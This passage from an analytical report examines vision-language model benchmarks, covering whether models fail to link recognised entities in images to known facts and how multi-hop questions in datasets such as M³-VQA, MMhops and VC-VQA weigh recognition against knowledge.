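A common mistake on questions about a spouse, parent or child was to name the person in the picture. The model had recognised the person but did not go on to name the relative. Pictures occasionally helped, for instance when a model could infer someone's native language from a French national team shirt. These gains offset some of the failures, so models must have failed to connect a picture with a known fact somewhat more often than the drops in the table show.

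Recognition was still a bigger obstacle for these models. LLaVA-1.5-7B named only 6% of the entities and Qwen2-VL 20%, even though Cohen and colleagues chose entities with widely read Wikipedia pages.

Ashok and colleagues tested seven models with stricter filters. Their pictures showed everyday objects, foods, landmarks and handwritten digits. The questions about digits were sums, such as "the digit in the image + 17". They kept a question for a model only if it could identify what the picture showed and answered correctly when given both the picture and the name. They also dropped questions that the model could guess from a meaningless image with no name. This left an average of 792 questions per model and dataset.

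The models answered 84.7% of these questions correctly when given the name and an image of random pixels, but 42.1% when given the picture without the name. The gap was widest for the sums, at 98.7% to 31.3%. Without the sums, the averages would be about 80% and 46%, assuming the four datasets count equally.

These gaps look far larger than the ones on PopVQA, mainly because the filters left only questions that the model had already answered correctly when given the name. The results are closer when the score with pictures is taken as a share of the score with names. That share was 50% for these models and 61% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on PopVQA.

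The two studies disagree about whether the strongest models have the problem. Ashok and colleagues found a wide gap even for GPT-4o. In *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 77% with names and 73% with pictures. The questions may explain some of the disagreement. Venhoff and colleagues used pictures of specific things with Wikipedia pages, while many of Ashok and colleagues' pictures show a common kind of object, such as a train. A question about "the object in the image" could then seem to be about that particular train instead of trains in general.

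### Why a picture might not bring up the fact

Venhoff and colleagues propose an explanation based on the order in which a model processes its input. A language model passes text through a stack of layers (32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Earlier research found that when the text names something, such as the Perito Moreno Glacier, the early layers retrieve facts about it at the position of the name. Later layers then pick out the fact needed to answer the question, such as the country, Argentina.

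In a LLaVA model, a vision network converts the picture into visual tokens, and a small connecting module passes them to the language model. These tokens do not resemble the words that the language model learned to process, so the model identifies the glacier only in its middle layers. By then, the input has already passed through the early layers that would have retrieved the facts, and it cannot return to them.

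Cohen and colleagues had found evidence of this timing by swapping pictures inside the model. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on a picture of one entity, such as LeBron James, and at a chosen layer replaced its visual tokens with those from a picture of another, such as the Spotify logo. When they made the swap at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the second entity. It usually named the first only when the swap came at about layer 20 or later. In the two LLaVA-MORE models, the change came at about layers 17 and 24.

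### Testing the explanation

Venhoff and colleagues compared three LLaVA models, which do much worse with pictures than with names, to Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which do hardly any worse. They added noise to the name or the picture and measured which layers mattered most for the answer. In the text-only language models, the answer depended on early layers at the name and on later layers at the end of the question. When given a picture, the three LLaVA models used only the later layers, while Gemma and Qwen used both, as the text-only models did with a name.

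The researchers then trained simple classifiers to identify the subject of a picture from a model's internal state at each layer. For the LLaVA models, the classifiers did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle onward. For Gemma and Qwen, they did well from the first layers. The pictures came from 50 general categories, so the results are only indirect evidence about specific landmarks or people.

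In the most direct test, Venhoff and colleagues tried to repair the LLaVA models. For each one, they took 100 questions that it had answered wrongly and its text-only counterpart had answered correctly. They then copied the text-only model's early-layer results for the name into the LLaVA model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they inserted the same results at random positions. However, they had chosen the non-random positions by calculating where the copy would most favour the text-only model's answer, an advantage the random control lacked. The test supports the explanation, but about two thirds of the errors remained.

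A result from Cohen and colleagues also counts against late recognition as the whole explanation for the gap. They looked for entities that the LLaVA-MORE models could still name when the visual tokens stayed frozen from one of the first five layers onward. The models can identify these entities early, so the gap should be smaller for them if late recognition causes it. Instead, the gap was 18 points in both models, compared with 15 and 17 points for the other entities.

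When given names, the models also scored higher on the entities they identified early, so their scores had further to fall. As a share of the score with names, the loss was slightly smaller for those entities (41% compared with 44% in one model, and 44% compared with 50% in the other), but early recognition did little to close the gap. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the visual tokens may contain the entity's identity, but that this information may not reach the words of the question early enough to be useful.

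### Does it help to write the name down first?

If the problem is that facts are attached to names, a model might avoid it by turning the picture into a name before answering. Venhoff and colleagues tried this by asking 14 models to reason step by step. Each model answered 1,000 questions about entities that it had identified correctly, and they compared its score with that of the text-only model it was built from, which received the name. (Some of the models, such as Gemma and GPT-4o, learned from text and images together and have no separate text-only version.)

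| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Without reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures. Four of those drops were only 2 to 4 points and could partly be chance. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the small gaps in Gemma and Qwen to how those models were trained. Gemma learned from images and text together from the start, and Qwen2.5-VL had far more training on images than the LLaVA models.

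Reasoning closed the gap for GPT-4o and almost or entirely closed it for the Pixtral models. It halved the gap for LLaVA-1.5-13B and left it unchanged for LLaVA-MORE-8B. It widened the gap for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which tended to give muddled answers when asked to reason.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B ended up 8 points ahead of its text-only counterpart. Better access to the facts in the text-only model cannot explain this lead. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have learned new facts during its training on images, or found clues in the pictures. Some of the LLaVA models' losses, on the other hand, may be facts that they forgot while learning to handle images. PopVQA avoids comparing models that may know different facts, because the same model answers both versions of a question.

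Vision-language models now routinely reason before answering, so failure to connect a recognised entity with a known fact probably matters less than it did in 2024. When Min and colleagues tested reasoning models on ViQuAE, about three quarters of the errors were misidentified entities. The remaining quarter or so must include some cases where the model didn't know the fact, so failures to make the connection can be only part of it.

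Ashok and colleagues argue that having the model describe the picture first only partly fixes the problem. It makes answers longer and takes more computation, and in a picture with many objects the model may leave out the one that matters. They suggest training the connecting module on factual questions as well as captions, but they didn't test this.

They did find that a simple classifier reading the internal state of one LLaVA model could predict with 93% to 99% accuracy whether the model would fail to connect picture and fact. On OK-VQA, whose questions had not passed through the same filters, a classifier was only 64% accurate, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common outcome. Vo and colleagues tried the harder task of predicting, before the model answered, whether it lacked a fact or just couldn't recall it from the picture, and did barely better than chance.

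### What happens to the benchmark score

Wang and colleagues designed VisualSimpleQA to score the visual and linguistic parts of a model separately. One of its 500 questions asks what year the brand on a large billboard in the image announced its commitment to precious metals. The text-only version names the brand, Piaget. The text-only score is meant to measure the linguistic part. The share of that score lost when the model has to use the image, called relative degradation, is meant to measure the visual part. They also report results for the 129 hardest questions.

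| Model | Text only | With image | Relative degradation | Text only, hard | With image, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.6 | 67.6 | 12.9% | 56.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4 | 61.4 | 20.7% | 54.3 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.8 | 64.0 | 12.1% | 47.3 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 63.4 | 51.2 | 19.2% | 38.8 | 27.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 53.2 | 34.6 | 35.0% | 31.8 | 17.8 |

GPT-4o lost more points to missing knowledge than to using the images. It failed 22.4% of the questions even in their text-only form, and using the image lowered its score by another 10 points. On the hard questions, it failed 43.4% in text-only form and lost another 19.4 points with the image.

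VisualSimpleQA doesn't check whether a model recognizes what is pictured, so its relative degradation counts a failure to connect picture and fact as a failure of vision. Poor recognition probably accounts for most of the degradation in most models. Venhoff and colleagues removed the pictures that a model couldn't identify, and all six models tested in both studies lost a smaller share of their score in that study than on VisualSimpleQA. GPT-4o lost 5% rather than 13%, and Pixtral-12B lost 12% rather than 35%. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

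The accuracy formula used earlier has the same weakness. Its k, the chance of a correct answer once the model has recognised the entity, has two parts,

k = s·c,

where s is the chance that the model has stored the fact and c is the chance that the picture brings it up.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of buildings (r = 0.8), has stored the architects of half of them (s = 0.5) and connects picture and fact 60% of the time (c = 0.6, close to the figure for LLaVA-1.5-7B on PopVQA). If it never guesses correctly, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%. Naming the building in the question raises the score to 50%, because the model no longer has to recognise the building or connect the picture to the fact. Attributing the whole gain to recognition would give an estimated recognition rate of 0.24 / 0.50 = 48%, instead of the true 80%.

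This problem affects closed-book models that answer directly from a picture, as PaLI-X did on InfoSeek, but not systems that first write out the entity's name and pass it to a language model. InfoSeek's oracle test used a system of the second kind, so the test could not have detected the problem.

Vo and colleagues provide the best estimate of how common each failure is. On PopVQA, the four open models they tested lacked the fact for about 37% of the questions, failed to recognise the entity for 9% to 23%, and failed to connect the two for 14% to 21%. On questions about plants and animals, missing facts accounted for 51% to 64%.

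How errors divide between recognition and recall depends heavily on what counts as recognition. When Vo and colleagues asked models to confirm a name with a yes or no, the models passed for at least 77% of the questions. When Cohen and colleagues asked models to produce the name themselves, the best one did so for 20% of the entities. The two studies tested different models, and Vo and colleagues used only a filtered sample of PopVQA, but confirming a name is also much easier than producing it. Under the stricter check, some of the cases that Vo and colleagues count as failures to recall a fact would probably count as failures of recognition.

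### Naming and nothing else

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes the opposite approach and excludes questions that require looking up a further fact. It also excludes questions that require reading text or doing arithmetic. Most of its 3,500 questions ask for the name of what a picture shows, such as a chestnut shortwing (a bird), the Cape of Good Hope or the EgyptAir logo. They cover nine categories: nature, places, culture, products, vehicles, entertainment, brands, sports and people. Answers must be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a bichon frise.

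When the benchmark came out in early 2026, no model reached 50%:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 46.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o | 22.2 |

These scores leave out the 500 questions about people, because many commercial models refuse to identify them. The models did best on sports and brands. On nature and culture, they often gave a general answer, such as "flower". They were also overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro reported at least 95% confidence in more than 85% of its answers.

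The scores are low partly because of how Zhou and colleagues chose the questions. They tested the candidates on five leading models, discarded every question that all five got right and removed some of the other easy ones. Of the questions that remained, 28% were ones that none of the five models had answered correctly. WorldVQA is therefore useful for comparing models, but a score of 47% doesn't mean that a model fails to recognise about half of the things people are likely to photograph. The answers to the difficult questions tend to be less common words in a large collection of web text, which suggests that these questions are difficult because they are about rare things and not just because the pictures are bad.

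Newer models have passed 50%. LLM Reference's *WorldVQA* (2026), a page that collects published scores, lists 58.1%, apparently for StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash, and 53.0% for ByteDance's Seed2.1-Pro. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 51.0%, below the 56.0% listed for the older Kimi K2.6. Kimi K3's score comes from the ForceAnswer version of the test, so differences of a few points may be due as much to the test procedure as to the model.

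Zhou and colleagues describe WorldVQA as a test of "atomic world knowledge", meaning what a model has memorised. In this report, everything up to the entity's name counts as recognition, so WorldVQA is almost purely a recognition benchmark. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a model can name a chestnut shortwing only if it has learned what one looks like. But a low score on WorldVQA is not evidence that a model lacks facts about the bird. Zhou and colleagues also leave open whether models that name things well do better on more complex tasks.

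A model that fails to name something may still have learned what it looks like. Min and colleagues took pictures from ViQuAE and PopVQA that a model named correctly in some, but not all, of eight attempts. Just before the first wrong guess in a failed attempt, they inserted an identifying detail into the model's written reasoning, such as the white domed stadium at Syracuse University. This raised the share of correct names by 13.3 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for a general description of the picture.

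## Do the benchmarks test chains of facts?

The benchmarks mostly don't test chains of facts. A typical InfoSeek question requires recognising one thing and looking up one fact about it, such as identifying a church and then finding out who designed it. Several newer benchmarks require further lookups, such as finding where the designer was born. Each extra step adds a fact to find but nothing new to recognise, so these benchmarks should depend more on knowledge than InfoSeek does. The results support this for questions that do form a chain. However, many "multi-hop" questions are lists of separate lookups, and some long questions are easier to guess because their wording contains more clues.

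### One recognition and one lookup

*MMhops-R1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts the steps in five older knowledge datasets. It counts one visual step and one text step each for OK-VQA, its successor A-OKVQA, ViQuAE and InfoSeek. For Encyclopedic-VQA, it counts one visual step and one or two text steps, because some of the questions have two hops. The paper counts recognition as a step, so a question with two steps by its count has one hop in the sense used here.

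Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *M³-VQA*, compared seven older datasets and also marked OK-VQA, ViQuAE and InfoSeek as having no multi-hop questions.

Both papers introduce rival benchmarks, so their authors have a reason to make the older ones look shallow. Zhang and colleagues call their dataset, MMhops, which has 31,117 examples, the first large-scale one for multi-hop questions about images. Their comparison leaves out KVQA, a 2019 dataset of 183,000 questions about people in photographs. Ma and colleagues say KVQA has many multi-hop questions.

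The criticism of InfoSeek is still right. Each of its generated questions comes from a single Wikidata triple, and the answers to its human-written questions are in the entity's own Wikipedia article, so one lookup is enough to answer either kind.

### Sequential and parallel questions

In a sequential question, each fact leads to the next. One example in M³-VQA is an image of a stadium with a question about which country its sport comes from. A model has to identify the stadium (in Aveiro, Portugal), find out that its sport is football, and then find the country football comes from, the United Kingdom.

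In a parallel question, the facts don't depend on one another. One example shows two cats and asks which country is the most common origin for their breeds and the Siamese. A model can look up the origins of the three breeds in any order and then compare them.

Football is the "bridging entity" in the stadium question, because it is the answer to the first part and the subject of the second. The idea comes from HotpotQA, a text-only dataset from 2018. Zhang and colleagues used bridging entities to lengthen existing questions:

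1. They took a one-hop question whose answer has its own Wikipedia article, such as "Which company manufactures this vehicle?" (Honda).
2. A language model read the article on Honda and wrote a new question that named the company: "What is the name of Honda's humanoid robot?" (ASIMO).
3. An automated check rejected the new question if a model could answer it without the word "Honda".
4. The language model merged the two questions by replacing "Honda" with a description, "the company that manufactures this vehicle".

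Repeating the process with ASIMO gave "When was the humanoid robot made by the company that manufactures this vehicle unveiled?" (October 2000). The check in the third step can miss clues in the merged question because it tests only the new question. Here, the merged question reveals that a vehicle manufacturer made the robot, and a well-read person might guess ASIMO from that.

Zhang and colleagues made parallel questions by having a language model compare two similar entities, then replacing both names with pictures. One question asks for the difference in maximum length between a silver gull and a kelp gull (the answer is 20 cm). Ma and colleagues used templates and Wikidata to make theirs, and made them longer by naming more entities in the text.

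The two types of question should affect the balance between recognition and knowledge differently. Suppose a model recognises 60% of churches, knows any given fact 60% of the time and never guesses. It can name the designer of 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of churches, and raising either ability to 70% would increase that to 42%. It can give the designer's birthplace for 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. Raising recognition to 70% would increase this score to 25.2%, but raising knowledge to 70% would increase it to 29.4%, because the question requires two facts.

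Now suppose the question shows two churches and asks how many years apart they were built. The model needs two recognitions and two facts, so it scores 0.36 × 0.36 = 13%, and either improvement would raise the score to 17.6%. The question is harder, but it doesn't favour knowledge over recognition. (Real facts aren't independent of one another, since a model that knows a building's architect is more likely to know its date too.)

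### What extra help adds on M³-VQA

M³-VQA came out in April 2026 and has 13,125 questions about 10,565 images. Some of the images come from InfoSeek and Encyclopedic-VQA, and others from image collections of celebrities, vehicles, logos and meals. Two thirds of the questions have three or more hops, where each hop is a Wikipedia page the model needs to answer the question.

Ma and colleagues tested 16 models. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 32.6% overall. It scored 47.9% on one-hop questions and 29.5% on two-hop ones. They also gave seven models increasing amounts of help, with these average scores:

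| Help given | Average score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 15.6 |
| Question and image | 24.5 |
| Names of the things pictured | 34.7 |
| Wikipedia sections with the facts | 45.1 |
| Exact sentences with the facts | 49.9 |

Names add about 10 points to the score with the image, and exact sentences add another 15. By this measure, the models lose somewhat more points to missing facts than to failures to recognise things. With both kinds of help, they still get only half of the possible score.

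Some of the missing half must come from trouble combining facts. Given the exact sentences, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 71.8% on one-hop questions but 45.0% on questions with four or more hops. A large model should rarely misread a single sentence, though, so its 28% failure rate on one-hop questions suggests that wording or labels also lowered its score. Text answers have to match an accepted answer exactly, and some of the evidence doesn't fully answer the question. For a question about whether three people were born in the same country, one of the supporting sentences says only that Jesse Plemons is an American actor.

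When Ma and colleagues checked for faulty labels and scoring, experts agreed with the reference answer for 93% of 200 questions and with the automatic score for 95% of 200 model answers. These errors are therefore unlikely to explain more than a small part of the missing half.

### Real chains depend much more on facts

Only 1,900 of the questions in M³-VQA (14%) are sequential. Of these, 998 have two hops and 902 have three. All the questions with four or more hops are parallel, so the dataset's high hop counts come mostly from asking about more things.

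Ma and colleagues don't give separate scores for sequential questions at each level of help, but their other figures are enough to work them out. Every question with only one starting entity is either a one-hop question or a sequential one. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 30.8% on the 2,992 questions with one starting entity and 47.9% on the 1,092 one-hop questions, so its score on the sequential ones was

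(2,992 × 30.8 − 1,092 × 47.9) / 1,900 ≈ 21.0%.

The same calculation for the other levels of help gives this breakdown for Qwen2.5-VL-72B:

| Help given | One hop (1,092) | Sequential (1,900) | Parallel (10,133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.2 | 4.1 | 19.1 |
| Question and image | 47.9 | 21.0 | 33.1 |
| Names | 65.2 | 24.8 | 46.7 |
| Exact sentences | 71.8 | 58.7 | 56.9 |

On sequential questions, names add 4 points and the sentences add another 34. On parallel questions, names add 14 points and the sentences another 10. On one-hop questions, names add 17 and the sentences another 7. This difference is hard to see in the overall averages because parallel questions make up more than three quarters of the dataset.

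Two other large models show the same pattern on the sequential questions. Names added about 2 points for GPT-4o and 3 for InternVL2.5-78B, while sentences added 25 and 22. The three types of question may use different kinds of pictures, which could explain some of the contrast. Even so, the pattern fits the arithmetic for the churches. Knowing a building's name doesn't help much if a model is missing one of the two or three facts that follow.

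All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Ma and colleagues also didn't systematically test whether step-by-step reasoning helps, though it helped many of the models that Venhoff and colleagues studied. Today's models would probably do better, particularly on the sequential questions.

### Why more hops can make a question easier

With the exact sentences, scores generally fall as the number of hops rises. Without any evidence, that isn't always so. GPT-4o did best without the image on the questions with the most hops:

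| Hops | Questions that name an entity | GPT-4o, no image | GPT-4o, with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4.7 | 51.6 |
| 2 | 31% | 13.2 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 36% | 19.1 | 24.3 |
| 4 or more | 82% | 28.8 | 27.9 |

The second column, taken from Ma and colleagues' counts of pictured and named entities, explains most of the rise. None of the one-hop questions name an entity, but most of those with four or more hops do. Nearly half of that last group show one entity and name three or four others in the text.

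The scoring also gives partial credit. One question asks, "Who are the owners of this building, Providence Park and Oxburgh Hall?" A model can look up or recall two of the three owners without using the picture. Ma and colleagues divide the number of correct answers by the number of different answers in the model's list and the reference list combined. A model that gives only those two owners scores 2/3. If it adds a wrong answer for the pictured building, it scores 2/4.

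GPT-4o's score with images is probably too low, because the model tends to refuse questions about people. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B also gained little from the image on questions with four or more hops, where its score rose from 23.9% to 29.2%. On one-hop questions, the image raised its score from 9.2% to 47.9%.

Retrieval shows the same shift from pictures to words. Ma and colleagues built a search system that splits a question into parts and searches for each one. Its text searches found 6% of the necessary Wikipedia pages for one-hop questions and 49% for those with four or more hops, while the share found by its image searches fell from 53% to 25%. A higher hop count in M³-VQA therefore often means that the question's text gives more information about what to look up.

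### Can a model follow a chain without identifying the entity?

Chains often pass through something broad, such as a country, a company or a sport. One MMhops example pairs a picture of Aurlandsfjord, a fjord in Norway, with a question about the highest temperature ever recorded in the driest place in its country. The intended chain runs from the fjord to Norway, then to Saltdal, then to 34.6°C. But a model might guess Norway from any fjord, so it doesn't have to identify this one. Similarly, the badge on a car is enough to identify Honda, and a view of the pitch may be enough to identify football.

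Results from a search system suggest that models often answer correctly without identifying the entity in the picture. *MMAgent-R²* (2026) describes a small model trained to compare a picture with candidates from Wikipedia and to reject them all if none matches. On the sequential questions in MMhops, the larger version of the system identified the right entity for 55.7% of questions but answered 67.2% correctly. It must therefore have answered at least 11.5% of all the questions correctly without identifying the entity, which is at least 26% (0.115 / 0.443) of the questions where identification failed.

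On InfoSeek, by contrast, the smaller version identified 63.6% of the entities but answered only 50.2% of the questions. The comparison is imperfect because the system can answer from memory without recording an entity, and 65% of the answers in MMhops are numbers, which don't have to be exact. Still, the results suggest that adding hops can make precise recognition less necessary.

Extra hops don't always lower scores either. The sequential questions in MMhops each require at least twice as many facts as InfoSeek questions, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answering without search, scored 19.5% on them and 19.6% on InfoSeek under nearly the same scoring rules.

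The parallel questions in MMhops are much harder for models, since a model has to identify both pictures and get a number for each:

| System | Sequential | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 34.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 29.4 |
| MMhops-R1, with search | 51.4 | 22.0 |
| *MMAgent-R²*, with search | 67.2 | 39.8 |

*MMAgent-R²* identified both entities in only 36.8% of the parallel questions, so recognition still limits its score there.

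Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, MMhops-R1, to search in several rounds. When they limited it to two searches, enough for one recognition and one lookup, it scored 39.9% on the sequential questions. With four searches it scored 51.4%, and a fifth made little difference. They take this as evidence that the questions need several steps. The extra searches helped, but the model answered many of the questions with only two, presumably by recalling or guessing the missing facts.

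### Millions of questions from templates

*ReasonVQA* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2025) builds chains of facts by putting one template inside another. For example, "What is the capital of the country where this church is located?" combines a template for the capital of something with a template for the country where something is located. The researchers used 182 question templates and 100 templates for the inner phrases to generate 4.2 million questions about 598,525 images.

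Only 5,430 of these questions, about 0.1%, have three hops. Two thirds have two hops and the rest have one. The wording is repetitive, with about 123,000 different questions for the 4.2 million pairs. In a check of 1,000 questions, 20 people judged 96% of the answers correct and 84% of the questions natural.

On a subset of 78,007 questions, GPT-4o scored 62.8, compared with 71.8 on OK-VQA. Qwen2.5-VL scored 59.3, compared with 84.9 on OK-VQA and 88.6 on VQAv2. These scores are averages of how similar each answer is in meaning to the reference answer, not percentages of correct answers.

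All the models did much worse on three-hop questions than on shorter ones. But they did only slightly better on one-hop questions than on two-hop ones, and some did worse. Tran and colleagues suggest that the longer questions provide more context. Another likely reason is that many two-hop questions have a country as the middle step. A model that can roughly locate a church can name the country's capital, but it may be unable to give the church's height, which is a one-hop question.

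### A small set that people checked

In *WikiVQABench*, Shbita, Li and Gentile (2026) put more effort into checking questions. A language model wrote 2,369 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia captions and Wikidata facts, and people reviewed all of them. The reviewers kept 344 and rejected the other 85.5% because they contained errors, didn't match the picture or didn't need outside knowledge.

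A small language model wrote the questions, so the rejection rate doesn't carry over to other benchmarks, but it does show how many bad questions an automated process can produce. MMhops relied on automated checks.

WikiVQABench tests knowledge more than chains of facts. Shbita and colleagues collected only facts directly connected to the main entity, so most questions probably have one hop, such as which city a pictured temple is in (Byblos, in Lebanon). They say combining facts can create multi-hop questions, but they don't report how many there are or how models score on them.

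The best of the 15 models tested, InternVL3-78B, scored 75.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 66.3%. Random guessing would score 25%. The benchmark has so few questions that the gap between the top two models is only 18 answers. Some questions also test very unusual knowledge, such as the codes a medical catalogue assigns to its subjects.

### Scores from newer models

In *VISPATH*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on parts of several of these benchmarks in September 2026. They objected that most existing questions have only two hops, and introduced VISPATH-Bench, a set of 2,000 sequential questions with two to four hops.

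| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonVQA, 1,951 questions | 54.9 | 62.4 |
| MMhops, 1,907 questions | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Encyclopedic-VQA, two-hop | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| VISPATH-Bench | 51.5 | 58.3 |

These scores are much too generous to compare with the earlier ones. Wu and colleagues convert each answer and its reference to embeddings and accept the answer if the embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.3, where identical answers score 1. GPT-4o's 76.8% on MMhops is more than twice its original score on the sequential questions. Most answers in MMhops are numbers or dates, and a wrong year may well be similar enough to the right one to count. GPT-5.4 beats GPT-4o on all four sets, but the scores don't show how many chains GPT-5.4 can follow correctly.

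Comparing shorter and longer chains is more useful because the scoring is the same throughout. On VISPATH-Bench, GPT-5.4 fell from 65.4% on two-hop questions to 52.7% on four-hop ones. PoG, which uses GPT-4o to search a database of facts, fell from 55.2% to 25.3%. Wu and colleagues gave PoG the correct starting entity because it can't see images, so its decline must come from difficulty in finding or following the facts, not from recognition.

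In most of these chains, the model needs the picture only at the start. Wu and colleagues give an example where it needs the picture again later: "Which league does the team shown on the player's jersey belong to?" A player may have belonged to several clubs, so a model that has identified the player still has to look at the jersey to know which club the question is about. VC-VQA also includes questions whose answers appear only in another photograph.

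## Do knowledge benchmarks neglect vision instead?

Knowledge benchmarks do neglect most visual skills. An InfoSeek question usually requires one difficult piece of recognition, naming the entity, and nothing else from the image. Several research groups have criticised InfoSeek and its successors for this. A benchmark can have this flaw and still favour recognition over knowledge, because its scores can depend heavily on naming things even when the questions test no other visual skill.

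### After the name, only text

*Visual-RAG* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system answering an InfoSeek question needs the image only to recognise the entity. Someone given the name Dominus Flevit could answer the question about it without seeing the photograph.

Ma and colleagues, who built VC-VQA, extend the criticism to OK-VQA, Encyclopedic-VQA and M³-VQA, the last of which some of them had released earlier in 2026. They object that systems discard the image after linking it to an entity, and that the outside knowledge in these datasets is almost all text, though some facts are visual, such as how a building looked in an earlier period.

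InfoSeek's rules made this hard to avoid, because they barred question writers from asking about visible attributes and required every answer to appear in a Wikipedia article.

*WikiSeeker* provides good evidence that the image adds little on InfoSeek once the search is done. It trained two readers and gave both text found by the same search system. The reader that also received the image scored 44.1%, and the text-only reader scored 43.5%. The readers were different models, so the 0.6-point gap is only a rough measure of what the image added.

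Another of their tests ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without the image. Given the section containing the answer, the model scored 88.5% with the image and 91.1% without it, so the image was a slight distraction. (The questions probably came from Encyclopedic-VQA, since it marks the section that holds each answer and InfoSeek doesn't.) When all the text was irrelevant, as it would be after a failed search, the image raised the score from 19.4% to 22.8%. This fits the earlier evidence that PaLI-17B answered some geography questions from the landscape.

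For their own benchmark, Wu and colleagues removed the image from the question and asked for visual facts that text rarely records. One question is about the colour of the stamens of *Chamaecrista nictitans*, a flowering plant. A model has to find a photograph that shows the stamens, but on average only about 5% of the photographs of a species show the feature in question. Even when they limited the search to the right species, the top-ranked photograph was useful only 26% of the time. So knowledge about an entity can be visual, and InfoSeek doesn't test this visual knowledge.

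### Three more uses for an image

VC-VQA, released in November 2026, has 30,000 questions in three equal groups. Applied to the church in Jerusalem, they would look like this:

- The answer is in another image. The model sees the church as it is today and has to say what stood beside it in a photograph from the 1950s.
- The model needs a visual clue before it can search. It sees several churches and has to say who designed the one shaped like a teardrop.
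- The model has to return to the image after searching. It sees the same churches and has to say which one dates from 1955 and where it is in the picture.

In a real example of the last kind, the question is who in a group photograph was born in the United States and where that person is in the image.

To make the questions about another image, Ma and colleagues took a captioned picture from Wikipedia, had a model write a question about it, and then replaced the picture with a different one of the same entity. For the other two groups, they collected pictures that show several people or things, linked each person or thing to Wikidata, and had a model describe what sets it apart visually. Experts checked 900 of the questions and agreed with 98.7% of the reference answers.

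These are the average scores of the 21 models they tested, in percent:

| Where the model needs vision | Closed-book | With entity names | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In another image | 52 | 53 | 82 |
| In a clue before the search | 38 | 74 | 89 |
| In the given image after the search | 38 | 80 | 89 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best closed-book score, the 57.1% given earlier. With the evidence, it scored 89.9%, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 90% (90.1%). The newest models tested date from early 2026, so today's leading models probably do better closed-book.

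Finding the evidence is much harder than using it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could search a prepared collection of Wikipedia pages in several steps, its score rose by less than 5 points, to 61.9%. Supplying the right evidence raised its score by almost 33 points.

### How much of VC-VQA is still naming?

Ma and colleagues find that models answer questions about the given image far more accurately when they are told the entity's name. They conclude that recognising entities is still a critical bottleneck, and that models recall textual facts much better once they have the name. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that VC-VQA goes beyond entity recognition, because naming the right thing is most of the difficulty for two thirds of its questions.

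The questions with a visual clue closely resemble InfoSeek questions. A model has to pick out the teardrop-shaped church among several, which InfoSeek doesn't require, but then it has to name the church and recall the architect, as in InfoSeek. Giving models only the names closes about 70% of the gap between the closed-book score and the score with the evidence. Some of that gain may come from models that avoid identifying people, since many of the pictures show celebrities. GPT-4o's score rose from 10.4% to 70.4% when it received the names.

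The gain from supplying names is probably inflated for the third group, because a correct answer there has to include the entity's name, and supplying it may give the model half the answer. Ma and colleagues added this requirement because models were guessing. If a picture shows three people and the question asks only what colour the American-born one is wearing, there are three colours to choose from. Qwen3.5-27B scored 81.4% on questions like that but 44.8% when it also had to name the person, so looking at the picture again was the easier part of the task.

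The questions about another image are the real departure from InfoSeek, though perhaps fewer of them need the other image than the design intends. Without any image, the models averaged 5% across all three groups, so they can't have averaged more than 15% on this one. Yet they scored 52% when they saw the "wrong" photograph of the right entity. If the photograph helped them by identifying the entity, adding the name should have helped too, and it hardly did. Nor did a larger model do better: Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.0% and its 72-billion-parameter sibling 51.3%, which makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the missing photographs. More likely, many things look much the same in both pictures, and the models answered from what they saw. (Refusals to guess without an image may also have lowered the 5%.)

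The missing photograph still matters for many of these questions, because supplying it raised the average score from 53% to 82%. Ma and colleagues also tested a web-searching agent, which scored 62.2% on this group with image search and 30.8% without it. They take this as proof that the questions depend on outside images. But the same model scored 53.2% with no search at all, so text results may have misled the agent when it lacked image search. The 9-point gain from 53.2% to 62.2% is a better guide to what the extra images contributed in practice.

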